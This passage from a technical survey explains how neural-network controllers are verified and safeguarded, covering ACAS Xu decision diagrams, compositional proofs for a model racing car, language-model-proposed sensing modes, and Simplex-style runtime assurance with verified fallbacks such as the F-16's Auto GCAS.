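| Matches every table entry | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keeps the scores | Yes | Approximately | No |
| Average time on a desktop computer | 123 microseconds | 1.6 microseconds | 0.45 microseconds |
| Average time on a small embedded board | Too large to load | 514 microseconds | 7.4 microseconds |

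Using 944 MB for comparison exaggerates the saving, because the tables store a score for every advisory and the diagrams store only the chosen advisory. Boniol and colleagues suggest about 94 MB, or roughly one byte per situation, as a fairer comparison, and the diagrams are still more than 30 times smaller than that. They are also much smaller than a network with a safety net, which earlier work put at 65 MB or more per table with one input fixed.

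The timings matter less because the system has a full second to choose each advisory. They are also rough. The fastest network run on the desktop supposedly took 9 nanoseconds, which is too short for about 13,000 multiplications.

There is still one diagram for each previous advisory, so the mode selects the rule as before. Engineers can now also find the exact switching conditions. The diagram used after clear of conflict contains every listed situation in which the system changes to weak right, and software can search that set. Hundreds of thousands of questions are too many for anyone to read as a rule, but engineers can check whether they satisfy a precise property. For example, Boniol and colleagues proved that all five tables give clear of conflict when a distant intruder is directly behind, flying in almost the same direction and no faster than the ownship.

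### When the tables fail the properties

They also searched the diagrams for violations of the ten properties from the 2017 Reluplex work. Four of the ten failed on at least one table, and the violating entries were in the original tables. The table below lists these four and property 8, which failed on its network but holds on the original table.

| Property | Networks in 2017 | Tables in 2026 |
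|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear of conflict has a good score if the intruder is distant and much slower | Holds on 41, no answer on 4 | Fails after clear of conflict, strong left and strong right |
| 2. In the same situation, clear of conflict never has the worst score | Holds on 1, fails on 35 | Fails after the same three advisories |
| 5. Strong right if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | Holds on the one network tested, after clear of conflict | Holds after clear of conflict, fails after weak right and strong right |
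| 7. No strong turn if vertical separation is large | No answer on the one network tested, after clear of conflict | Holds after clear of conflict, fails after weak left and weak right |
| 8. Weak left or clear of conflict if vertical separation is large, after weak left | Fails on the one network tested | Holds |

These failures are less serious than they look, because Properties 5 and 7 were originally claims about a single network, the one used when the previous advisory was clear of conflict. The table for that advisory satisfies both properties. They fail only for other previous advisories, which the 2017 versions of the properties did not cover.

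Properties 1 and 2 are about scores, which the diagrams don't contain, so Boniol and colleagues must have checked them in some altered form. The two have identical conditions and failed on the same three tables, as we would expect if both had become "the advisory is clear of conflict". That would be a poor requirement, because the conditions include an ownship flying at 1,145 feet per second straight toward a nearly stationary aircraft 56,000 feet away, about 50 seconds before a collision. A turn seems reasonable there, so if the table's advisory is a turn, the property is probably wrong.

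The tables can be wrong too. Julian and colleagues found that an earlier table often interrupted a turn with a clear-of-conflict advisory before the danger had passed, and its scores had to be revised. A safety net or decision diagram built from that table would have reproduced the fault exactly. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the tables or the properties should be treated as correct. It seems safer to treat neither as final and have someone investigate each disagreement between them, because the tables optimise an objective that people chose, and the properties record what people expected of the result.

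Neither one establishes whether the aircraft stay apart, which depends on closed-loop behavior. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues trained 50 networks for small drones that agreed with their table in 94.4 percent of situations. In some regions, a small change in the input could make a network depart from the table's advisory. But when they followed whole encounters forward under simplified assumptions about how the aircraft move, the networks avoided every collision. Exact agreement with a table is therefore not necessary for safety, nor is it sufficient if the table has a fault.

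### What the system loses without scores

The decision diagrams keep only the best advisory for each situation, and so do the safety nets of Christensen and colleagues, who trained their networks to pick an advisory instead of estimating every score. Losing the scores is a problem when there are several intruders, because ACAS Xu can handle them by scoring each advisory separately for each intruder and adding the scores. Here is an invented example with two intruders, where lower scores are better and strong turns score worse than anything shown.

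| | Intruder A | Intruder B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 20 | 11 | **31** |
| Weak left | 30 | **8** | 38 |
| Weak right | **8** | 30 | 38 |

A system that kept only the best advisories would have weak right for A and weak left for B, with no way to choose between them. The scores show that flying straight on is the best compromise.

Boniol and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that the diagrams work correctly for a single intruder. But Julian and colleagues describe a second use for scores that applies even with one intruder. The sensors are imperfect, so the system considers several possible positions for the intruder, weights them by how likely they are, and picks the advisory with the best weighted score. The system also adjusts scores in flight, for instance to avoid ending a strong turn too early. A diagram that stores only advisories can't support either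 the weighting or the adjustments. Adding the scores would take about 15 more binary digits and make the diagrams much larger.

### What the network still contributes

If a system rounds every situation to a grid point and needs only the advisory, a network adds very little. The simplest alternative is a list with one byte per situation, where each byte's position identifies its situation. This list would take up about 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, compared with 4.76 and 222.83 MiB for the safety nets. It also matches the table exactly and needs no training. Packing two advisories into each byte would reduce the VCAS list to about 17 MiB, which is less than the estimated 20 MiB for a more compact VCAS safety net.

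Combining a network with a store of its errors can still work well elsewhere. Zhou, Candan and Zou (2023) use this approach for databases in *DeepMapping*, where a network predicts a record's contents from its key and a compressed table stores the records the network gets wrong. They point out that the compression depends on patterns in the data. The ACAS Xu tables have strong patterns, since large regions share one advisory, but a decision diagram can exploit these without introducing errors that must be stored.

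The case for networks is stronger when the system needs scores. The 2018 network of Julian and colleagues estimated all 600 million scores using 2.4 MB and gave the wrong advisory in about 2 percent of situations, compared with more than 6 percent for decision trees of up to 100 MB. Nobody has yet shown that an exact method can store the scores in a few megabytes.

A network can also smooth over the abrupt jumps between grid points. In simulation, the single large network reduced near-collisions from 15.5 to 12.7 per 100,000 encounters. The first set of 45 small networks had a rate of 18.5, compared with 14.7 for a revised table. Improved training lowered the networks' rate to 14.5, but the difference from the table is too small to matter much. In one encounter, the small networks prevented a near-collision by raising the alarm seven seconds before the table would have. A safety net that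 rounds to the nearest grid point loses this benefit because it raises the alarm only when the table would.

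## One network per mode, with a learned mode predictor

In ACAS Xu, the mode is the last advisory issued, so it is always available to the controller. Many other controllers have to infer their mode. A car in an unfamiliar building should steer differently in a straight corridor and at a sharp corner, but its sensors may not show which is ahead until it is close. One solution is to train a network for each mode and add a mode predictor, a learned component that infers from sensor data which mode should apply. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) did this for a simulated racing car in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, and proved that the car never hits a wall on any track built from five kinds of segment, even though the predictor sometimes picks the wrong mode.

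### The car and its networks

The F1/10 is a model racing car about a tenth the size of a real one. It senses walls with LiDAR, which uses laser rays to measure the distance to whatever each ray hits, up to 5 metres away. A full scan has 1,081 rays, but verification gets exponentially harder as the number of rays grows, so Ivanov and colleagues used 21. The controller gets only these 21 distances, with no direct reading of the car's position, direction or speed. It sets the steering ten times a second. The throttle stays constant, which gives a top speed of 2.4 metres per second.

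The tracks are corridors 1.5 metres wide, with five types of segment: straight, 90-degree left and right turns, and 120-degree left and right turns. People chose these types, and each has its own mode. Ivanov and colleagues trained only two steering networks, one for each type of right turn. For a left turn, the car mirrors the scan and reverses the steering. On a straight, it uses the network for 90-degree turns.

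The mode predictor consists of six more networks. Five are exit detectors, one for each mode, and the sixth picks a new mode. The controller repeats the same steps at every scan:

1. The exit detector for the current mode reads the scan.
2. If it outputs "not exited", the mode stays the same.
3. If it outputs "exited", the sixth network picks a mode from the scan.
4. The steering network for that mode sets the steering.

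The controller's only memory is the stored mode, which is explicit, but the switching rule is learned. Some errors are unavoidable, because a sharp corner more than 5 metres away looks the same as a straight corridor. The car can recover from a wrong choice by the sixth network, because the exit detector for that mode should output "exited" at the next scan, and the sixth network then picks again.

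### Entry sets and exit sets

The proof gives each segment type an entry set and an exit set, which are ranges of positions, directions and speeds. It must then establish three things.

- The car starts the first segment in that segment's entry set.
- From every state in a segment's entry set, the car reaches the exit set without hitting a wall, and it does not leave the segment in any other state.
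- Every state in a segment's exit set lies in the entry set of whichever segment comes next.

The three conditions allow the predictor to pick the wrong mode, as long as the car still gets through safely. The second condition applies to the whole controller, including the predictor and every steering network. If the possible scans at some moment lead to two different modes, the verification software follows both, and both must end in the exit set.

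Choosing the sets by hand would be difficult, so a program proposes them from simulated drives. It starts with small boxes and drives the car from random states inside them. If the car leaves a segment in a state outside the exit box, the program enlarges that box to include the state, and enlarges the next entry box if necessary. If a box would have to include a state that led to a crash, the attempt fails. Ivanov and colleagues went through the whole procedure three or four times with different rewards before they had a controller they could verify.

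### From two segments to any number

Suppose a track begins with a 90-degree right turn, followed by a 120-degree left turn. The ranges below are the ones the program found.

1. The car enters the right turn heading north. It is 0.75 to 0.83 metres from the left wall, points within a quarter of a degree of straight ahead, and travels at 2.4 metres per second. This is the entry set.
2. The check on right turns shows that the car gets round the corner and leaves heading east, 5.67 to 5.75 metres north of where the segment began.
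3. The left wall of the new corridor is 6.5 metres north of that point, so the car is again 0.75 to 0.83 metres from the left wall. Its speed and direction are also back in the original ranges.
4. All five segment types share one entry set, so the car is now in the entry set for the left turn. The check on left turns covered every state in this set, so it applies no matter how the car took the right turn.

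The car also leaves the left turn in the shared entry set, so the same argument covers a third segment, a fourth, and so on. The same few checks cover all of the nearly 10 million ways to arrange ten segments. The approximation errors that were a problem in the ACAS Xu analyses can't build up from one segment to the next, because each check starts again from the whole entry set.

Straights need an extra step because they can be any length above a minimum. The scan looks the same all the way along a straight, so it is enough to prove that the car keeps returning to a small range of positions and directions, further along each time.

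The guarantee holds only if the car begins within a strip about 10 centimetres wide, already at top speed and pointing almost exactly down the corridor. A car that starts from rest is outside the entry set and would need another proof. The track must also consist of exactly these segments, so the guarantee doesn't cover a 100-degree turn or a narrower corridor.

*Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (2022) handles a different case, in which the task is known in advance. It describes a program that checks whether some sequence of trained controllers completes the task from every starting state in a given set, and computes the sequence if one exists. For the racing car, nobody knows the order of the segments beforehand, so the proof has to cover every possible order.

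### Four years of processor time

To limit approximation errors, Ivanov and colleagues divided the entry set for each turn into 1,000 boxes and verified each one separately.

| Segment | Boxes | Average branches per box | Average hours per box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-degree right | 1,000 | 8.22 | 5.80 |
| 90-degree left | 1,000 | 6.77 | 7.08 |
| 120-degree right | 1,000 | 12.17 | 12.22 |
| 120-degree left | 1,000 | 14.62 | 11.41 |
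| Straight, first stretch | 20 | 1.35 | 0.93 |
| Straight, repeated stretch | 1 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

This adds up to about 36,500 hours of processor time, or more than four years. The work would take about 19 days if spread evenly across their machine's 80 cores. Left turns needed their own checks because the predictor, unlike the steering, isn't symmetric.

The neural networks take only about 5 percent of the time. Most of the rest goes to the car's motion and the laser rays. When a ray could hit either of two walls, the software has to follow both possibilities. This happens more often in a 120-degree turn because the space inside it is wide.

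A small delay in the controller also added a lot of computation. The car travels 24 centimetres between steering updates, so it can be up to 24 centimetres into a new segment before the controller responds. Without this uncertainty, each turn needed only 20 boxes, and the four turns together took about 210 hours.

Ivanov and colleagues also verified a version of the controller that receives the car's exact position and the true segment type. The verification took about four hours in total, for an entry set 30 centimetres wide. This version had smaller steering networks and needed no separate checks for left turns, but these differences can't explain most of the time saved compared with the main proof. Nearly all the time the main proof took seems to come from inferring the car's situation from laser rays.

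### One network for the whole track

For comparison, Ivanov and colleagues trained single networks to drive one complete track. They tried three sizes, with up to 256 units in each of two layers, and none completed a lap safely. The separate networks, combined with the predictor, trained quickly and drove well on every track.

This is reasonable evidence that dividing the task makes training easier, but the comparison slightly favours the divided controller. That controller had several rounds of reward changes, and its predictor learned from scans labelled with the correct segment. The training curves also leave out the predictor's training. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that a larger network or a different reward might have worked.

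Since no single network could drive a lap, there was none to verify. In an earlier paper, *Case Study* (2019), Ivanov and other colleagues trained twelve single networks with 21 laser rays and tried to prove that each could drive for seven seconds through one right turn. They succeeded with seven of the networks. They also made two attempts with 61 rays, but had to abandon both.

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) reports a similar contrast for systems with random disturbances. A single policy for the whole task had no formal guarantee, while separate policies for its parts had proven lower bounds on the probability of success.

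### Verified controllers in a real corridor

The 2021 proof assumes that every laser ray returns the correct distance. In a real building, a shiny surface can deflect a ray so that the sensor registers open space where there is a wall. *Case Study* tested the effect of these reflections by running each of the twelve single networks ten times in a real corridor with most of the reflective surfaces covered, and ten times with them exposed.

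| | Crashes with surfaces covered | Crashes with surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven verified networks | 6 of 70 runs | 23 of 70 runs |
| Five unverified networks | 5 of 50 runs | 21 of 50 runs |

One of the verified networks crashed in all ten runs with the surfaces exposed. The proofs were still somewhat informative, because the networks that were harder to verify crashed more often. Two of the seven needed an especially fine division of the starting positions, and these two crashed in 18 of their 20 exposed runs, while the other five crashed in 5 of 50. A network that reacts sharply to small changes in its input is both harder to verify and more affected by a missing ray.

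The 2021 divided controller would face the same problem, and a missing ray could mislead both its mode predictor and its steering. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) begins to address this by modeling the missing rays in a form that verification software can use.

### Bounding the chance of a crash

If even one state in the entry set could lead to a crash, the 2021 proof fails and gives no indication of how likely a crash is. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pattern with probabilities. Its entry condition limits how likely the car is to be in each state. If the chance of failure is at most ε whenever a segment begins under this condition, and a car that gets through meets the condition again, then the chance of failing somewhere in k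 segments, in any order, is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For the simulated car, ε was 0 on tracks with only straights, 0.13 with right turns added, and 0.74 with left turns as well. Over four segments, the last two values give bounds of about 43 percent and more than 99 percent. These bounds are loose, since an exact calculation gave at most 6.9 percent for a fixed sequence of four right turns from a good starting position, and at most 33.8 percent for four left turns.

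Watson and colleagues advise against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the model puts the car on a coarse grid. The model also assumes a perfect mode predictor, which the 2021 proof did not. The figures are more useful for comparing modes, and they clearly show that left turns are the part of the controller to improve.

### Modes proposed by a language model

The segment types were an obvious choice of modes for the racing car. For tasks where the choice is less obvious, Krishna and colleagues' system, LEMCA, uses a language model to propose the modes. They aim to save energy and computing by using resource-intensive sensors only when the task requires them. They don't try to prove that the controllers are safe.

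A design is a tuple D = (Σ, Γ, δ, ν), where Σ is the set of modes, Γ gives the sensors and their settings for each mode, δ is the switching rule, and ν determines the initial mode. Each sensor setting has a cost per step. The search minimizes expected total cost over designs whose expected reward reaches a chosen target.

The language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes each design as a Python program. The search starts with single-mode designs and keeps a population of 20. In each round the model revises existing designs to produce three new ones, and the system builds and tests a controller for each. In the tasks that use reinforcement learning, building and testing a controller takes three stages.

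1. Reinforcement learning trains the control networks while the written rule δ does the switching.
2. The control networks stay fixed while the system trains a monitor for each mode, a network that imitates δ by predicting the next mode from that mode's sensors and the action just taken.
3. The monitors take over and stay fixed while reinforcement learning adjusts the control networks.

The savings, usually at least 20 percent, depend on how demanding the performance targets are. In three of the tasks, the target was only 72 to 77 percent of the reward earned by a controller with perfect information, so part of the savings comes from the low targets.

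Krishna and colleagues also tested how much the language model contributed. For a task of steering a point into a small disk, they wrote four mode structures by hand, based on ones the model had found, and used a standard optimiser to tune the numbers. The best of these matched or slightly beat the model's designs at two of the three performance targets, after about 30 to 48 trials, but none did at the middle target. The model's main advantage was that nobody had to supply the structure first.

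### Cruise, alert and panic

The largest saving, about tenfold, came in a navigation task. A disk-shaped robot has to cross an area with up to 35 obstacles, some of them moving, using a noisy radar. The search found a design with three modes:

- In cruise, with no obstacle in sight, the robot uses cheap planning settings and replans less often.
- In alert, when an obstacle comes near, it steers actively.
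- In panic, when an obstacle is dangerously close, it uses much more computing to react as fast as it can.

The comparison is strong because Krishna and colleagues tested 768 single-mode configurations. But a robot that meets the loosest performance target may still be far from safe. That target permits one collision for every 30 steps in all but the worst tenth of episodes, and obstacles in this simulation don't physically stop the robot.

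This task uses an ordinary planning program to choose the robot's movements, with no reinforcement learning or monitors. The written rule works directly on the radar readings, so people can read the exact rule that runs. Noise in the radar can still trigger a switch at the wrong moment.

### When the monitor departs from the written rule

In the tasks with reinforcement learning, there are several reasons why the monitors might switch at different times from the written rule.

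The learned monitors have less information than the written rule, and in one design they have almost none. In that design, the task is to catch a ball that hangs from a cup by a cord. The controller uses four low-quality rays while the cord is nearly taut, a better scan as the ball swings over the cup, and no sensors after the catch. If the written rule includes a switch back to an earlier mode when the ball falls out, the monitor for the last mode can't follow it reliably, however well it is trained, because it has no sensor data to detect the fall.

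The second stage of training blurs the timing of each switch over three steps on either side, so that the monitors learn a gradual boundary. The monitors learn only from runs in which the written rule did the switching, so a monitor that switches too early may put the robot in situations that those runs never contained.

The third stage then makes such errors harder to notice. It adapts the control networks to the monitors but keeps the monitors fixed, so a controller can get a high reward while switching modes at quite different times from the written rule. The reported rewards are therefore weak evidence of how closely the controller's switching matches the rule.

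Krishna and colleagues don't report how closely the monitors agree with the written rule, and nobody else seems to have measured it. This should be easy to measure, because the simulator has all the information the rule needs. An engineer could run the rule alongside the monitors and record how often they choose the same next mode, how early or late each switch comes, and which switches the monitors miss. Until someone does this, the program remains weak evidence of when the robot will change mode, although it is good evidence of what the designer intended.

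Ivanov and colleagues also give no error rate for their predictor, saying only that it sometimes picks the wrong mode far from a turn and corrects itself later. The omission matters less in their case because their proof uses the modes the predictor actually selects, including the wrong ones.

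## A learned controller with a verified fallback

The proof for the racing car covered everything its networks could do, and took more than four years of processor time. A designer can avoid most of this work by adding a second controller. The learned controller acts until a monitor finds that safety could be lost, and then a simple controller that engineers have already verified takes over. This is about the simplest explicit mode structure. People choose both modes and write the switching rule, and training shapes only the learned controller's behavior. The safety nets for ACAS Xu also back up a network, but they correct its stored errors rather than switch to a second control law.

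### From software upgrades to neural networks

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture, and it predates its use with neural networks. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes it as a way for factories and defence systems to replace control software while it is running. The usual protection against failures was to run the same program on several computers and take a majority vote, which makes upgrades awkward. If a minority of the computers get the new version, it has no effect, and if a majority get it and it has a bug, the system fails. Simplex instead runs the new software alongside a trusted safety controller. In one demonstration, audience members inserted bugs into the control program while a personal computer balanced an upside-down pendulum, and the balancing got no worse.

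*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs, one fast but unverifiable and the other slow but verified. The computer runs the fast program, checks that its output is sorted, and uses the slow one if the check fails or the fast one takes too long. A control command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is right. But a monitor can check whether the simple controller could still handle the resulting state. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

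### Why one more step is enough

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses "run-time assurance" as a general term for systems that check and correct a controller while it operates. It distinguishes states where nothing has gone wrong yet from states where the system can still avoid failure. For example, a car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour hasn't crashed yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

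The Simplex proof therefore needs a set of states R, which depends on the fallback and has two properties:

- No state in R is a collision or any other failure.
- If the fallback acts from a state in R, the next state is also in R.

Before each step, the monitor predicts the state that the learned controller's action would lead to. If that state is in R, the action goes ahead; otherwise the fallback acts. A system that starts in R never leaves it, because the monitor allows only learned actions that keep it in R and the second property guarantees the same for fallback actions. So after any learned step, the fallback can still keep the system safe.

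R is an inductive invariant, like the bound on the recurrent thermostat's memory, but this proof doesn't use the network's weights. The network can be any size, and developers can retrain or replace it without repeating the proof. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for this reason, since complete verification of realistic learned systems is not yet feasible.

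Engineers can compute R in advance, or the monitor can simulate the fallback at every step and check that it reaches a condition known to be safe, such as a standstill. Simulation is often the only practical choice for complicated systems, although long predictions are less accurate. Simulation also works when the fallback isn't simple. Hobbs and colleagues point out that even a neural network can propose the recovery path, if the system stores the last path that passed the check and follows it when no new path passes.

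### Braking before a wall

Suppose a learned controller is driving a car toward a wall at a steady 10 metres per second. The fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks the gap to the wall every 0.1 seconds. The stopping distance from speed v with deceleration a is v²/(2a), which here is 100/10 = 10 metres. The car travels another metre between checks, so at each check the fallback must take over unless the gap is at least 11 metres.

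If the gap is 11.4 metres at one check, the learned controller continues, and the gap is 10.4 metres at the next. Another step would leave only 9.4 metres, so the fallback brakes now and the car stops with 0.4 metres to spare. A monitor that checked only whether the car could stop from its current position would have allowed the extra step, and the car would have hit the wall at about 2.4 metres per second.

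The 11-metre threshold also depends on the speed being steady. If the learned controller can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the car could be travelling at 10.2 metres per second by the next check, and the threshold rises to 11.4 metres. So the monitor has to account for the action the controller proposes, or assume the worst one.

Suppose the engineers aren't sure of the brakes and assume only 4 metres per second squared. The stopping distance becomes 12.5 metres and the threshold 13.5. If the brakes are really as good as before, the monitor switches to the fallback 2.5 metres, or a quarter of a second, earlier than necessary. The learned controller also has to drive more slowly near obstacles, since the monitor would allow only about 9 metres per second with a gap of 11 metres. This makes almost no difference on an open road, but in a crowded space the fallback would be in charge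 much more often.

### Neural Simplex and the return of control

In the original Simplex architecture, the complex controller stayed off after a failure until someone turned it back on. This suits a faulty software upgrade, but a robot that has stopped in front of one obstacle still needs to reach its destination. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses a neural network as the complex controller and adds a rule for returning control to it, along with a way to retrain it while the fallback is in control.

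One test system is a simulated rover with 32 distance sensors and a top speed of 0.8 metres per second, which has to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The fallback brakes to a stop, picks a safe direction at random, turns and drives off that way. It takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres. That distance is the sum of the 0.2 metres the rover needs to brake from top speed, the 0.2 metres it must keep from any obstacle, and 0.01 metres for anything that sticks out between two sensor beams.

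The network gets control back only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 0.4 metres is the distance the rover can cover in five steps at top speed, so the monitor can't switch again for at least four steps. This gap prevents rapid switching, as the thermostat's range between 19 and 21 degrees does.

For their other systems, Phan and colleagues simulate the network forward and return control to it if the monitor wouldn't need to intervene within a set number of steps. The choice between these rules doesn't affect safety, as long as the network's first action after the handover would pass the monitor.

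While the fallback drives, the network keeps proposing actions, but the rover does not carry them out. A simulator predicts where each action would have led after one step, and training penalises the actions that the monitor would have rejected. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 updates to the network. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the fallback, ending a run as soon as it proposed an action that the monitor would have rejected.

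| Outcome of 1,000 test runs | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Proposed a rejected action | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |
| Average return | −9,137 | −684 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than another 3 million samples of ordinary training, probably because they concentrated on situations the rover actually meets. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so some of the gain may be specific to that layout.

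### Learning behind a shield

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which is a problem when an error can break a machine. Researchers call a monitor and fallback that block unsafe actions a "shield", and they often use it during training as well as afterward.

A shield can also prevent the network from learning to be safe. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a pendulum in two ways. In one, the fallback's action replaced each action the monitor rejected, and the network trained on the replacement, so it never trained on the results of its own unsafe actions. In the other, the network trained on its own rejected action with a large penalty, and the fallback brought the run to a safe end. After a million training steps, the networks trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 tests, after about 15 steps on average. The penalised networks lasted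 all 500 steps in every test, and their average returns were around 4,600, compared with 113 or less for the networks trained on replacements.

A fixed shield has another drawback, which is that it limits what the learner can try. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, tackled this with REVEL, a method that improves the shield along with the network. Its policy is

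h(s) = f(s) if every state that f(s) could lead to is in φ, and g(s) otherwise

Here f is the neural network, g is the shield, and φ is the invariant that proves g safe. The shield divides the possible states into regions and uses a linear formula in each, so verification software can handle it quickly. The same couldn't be done for the networks, since the best software of the time failed to verify even one of them within half an hour. REVEL starts from a shield that an engineer has written and repeats three steps:

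1. Train a network to imitate the current shield.
2. Improve the network by reinforcement learning, with the shield ready to step in.
3. Search for a new shield that imitates the improved policy as closely as possible but is still provably safe. The search splits regions in two and fits a new formula to each part.

The network never has to pass verification. Under fairly strong assumptions, Anderson and colleagues also bound how far the shields can fall short of the best possible shield. The bound gets worse as the shield becomes more likely to intervene, because the network learns nothing from actions it didn't choose.

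The experiments compared REVEL on ten simulated tasks with DDPG, a standard learning algorithm, and CPO, which is designed to limit safety violations. DDPG and CPO each violated the safety rules during training on eight of the ten tasks. On a pendulum task, CPO averaged 9,906 violations per run and DDPG averaged 92. On a driving task, CPO averaged 22 and DDPG averaged 4,956. REVEL rules out violations for a fixed number of steps if its model of the task is right. It was competitive with or better than DDPG on seven tasks, and it beat a fixed shield on four.

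The difference is clearest in the cruise-control task, where a car must follow another as closely as possible. The car with the fixed shield slowed down first. REVEL's car closed the gap further and braked later without crashing, while the DDPG and CPO cars both crashed. On eight of the ten tasks, though, building shields took 87 percent of the training time on average, and the slowest task took more than seven hours. These results are from 2020 and the tasks are small, so the results are better evidence that the method works than of how it would compare with current learning algorithms.

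### Auto GCAS on the F-16

The F-16 fighter has carried a fallback of this kind since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the learned controller. The same proof applies to both, because it doesn't depend on who or what is in control. According to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, repeatedly predicts the path of a single recovery manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls level and pulls up at 5 g. If that path, plus a buffer, would touch the terrain on its digital map, the system takes control until the aircraft is clear.

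Hobbs and colleagues describe how a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the F-16 version is still being expanded and upgraded.

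Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system won't act during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed, and the pilot can turn it off. These exceptions leave gaps in the invariant, which the designers accepted because pilots might otherwise switch the system off and lose its protection entirely.

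There is less evidence from real vehicles for learned controllers. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) describes a demonstration with a neural network that steers an aircraft on the ground. According to the project's page on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the monitors intervened when the learned component had a simulated defect.

### When the model is wrong

The proof's guarantee depends on how accurately it models the physical system. If the engineers in the braking example assume the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared and the road allows only 4, the fallback takes over too late and the car hits the wall at between 3.5 and 4.5 metres per second. The usual remedy is to use a worst-case model, which gives a range of possible next states, and require all of them to be in R. REVEL does this, but its worst-case models are hand-built, and Anderson and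 colleagues warn that a user who gets the model or the safety rule wrong may have a false sense of security.

The monitor also has to know the current state. If the distance sensor can be off by half a metre, the threshold in the braking example becomes 11.5 metres. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) argues that the conditions for swapping the learned controller without redoing the safety case had never been stated precisely, and that a common certification pattern violates them. A swap could go wrong if engineers measured the sensor's error while one network was driving, then installed another that took the car into places where the sensor works less well. The half-metre limit on the error would no longer hold, even though the monitor was unchanged.

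Both controllers can also fail together. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) notes that the safety case has to cover any sensors, power supplies and processors the two share. Auto GCAS has integrity checks because a faulty navigation unit could cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

### Switching back and forth

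A monitor that returns control as soon as its condition allows may have to take it away again almost immediately. In the braking example, the fallback takes over at 10.4 metres, with 0.4 metres to spare. Once the car has slowed to 4 metres per second, another step of a tenth of a second at that speed uses exactly 0.4 metres, so the monitor returns control to the learned controller for one step and then brakes again. The car now stops right at the wall instead of 0.4 metres short of it. Frequent switching can also wear out the actuators and make the ride unpleasant.

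Phan and colleagues' stricter rule for returning control prevents most of this chatter. Another remedy is to replace the switch with a filter that makes the smallest change to the learned controller's action needed to keep the system safe. Hobbs and colleagues say that such filters eliminate the chatter, but Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, say that filters introduce it. Whether a filter causes chatter probably depends on how it is built. Either way, using a filter gives up the explicit mode, because one controller no longer hands over to the other.

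### Cautious monitors

The learned controller can only enter states from which the fallback can recover, so a weak fallback restricts even an excellent network. The monitor may restrict it further, because engineers can often prove recovery from only some of those states. REVEL addresses this by improving the fallback. Jäger and colleagues use several fallbacks and work out at run time which states are safe in the current context, switching between fallbacks to give the learned controller more room. In their tests, this kept a mobile robot safe despite injected faults. The robot's main controller was trained to imitate examples. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) has the safe and learned parts cooperate earlier, when interpreting sensor data.

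The developers of Auto GCAS measured how much caution pilots would accept. In a 1995 study, pilots dived toward the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The developers concluded that pilots wouldn't find a recovery a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds left. The limit mattered because, according to one pilot, a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

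These figures don't carry over to other machines. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies Simplex to two deep-learning systems, notes that the switching rule has to be designed separately for each use.

### Behaviour that the safety proof doesn't cover

Within R, the learned controller can do anything. The proof still holds if a rover drives in circles, or if it stops safely in front of every obstacle and never reaches its destination. Anyone can see which controller is in charge and why it changed, but this doesn't show what the network will do next.

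The proof may not cover every kind of harm. Phan and colleagues also tested an artificial pancreas, which should keep blood glucose between 4 and 11 millimoles per litre. The fallback turns off the insulin. With a deliberately undertrained network, the fallback had to step in during 250 of the first 400 runs, and after retraining it wasn't needed in the remaining 9,600. The monitor checks only that glucose won't fall below 4. The guarantee leaves out the upper limit because turning off the insulin doesn't help a patient whose glucose is too high.

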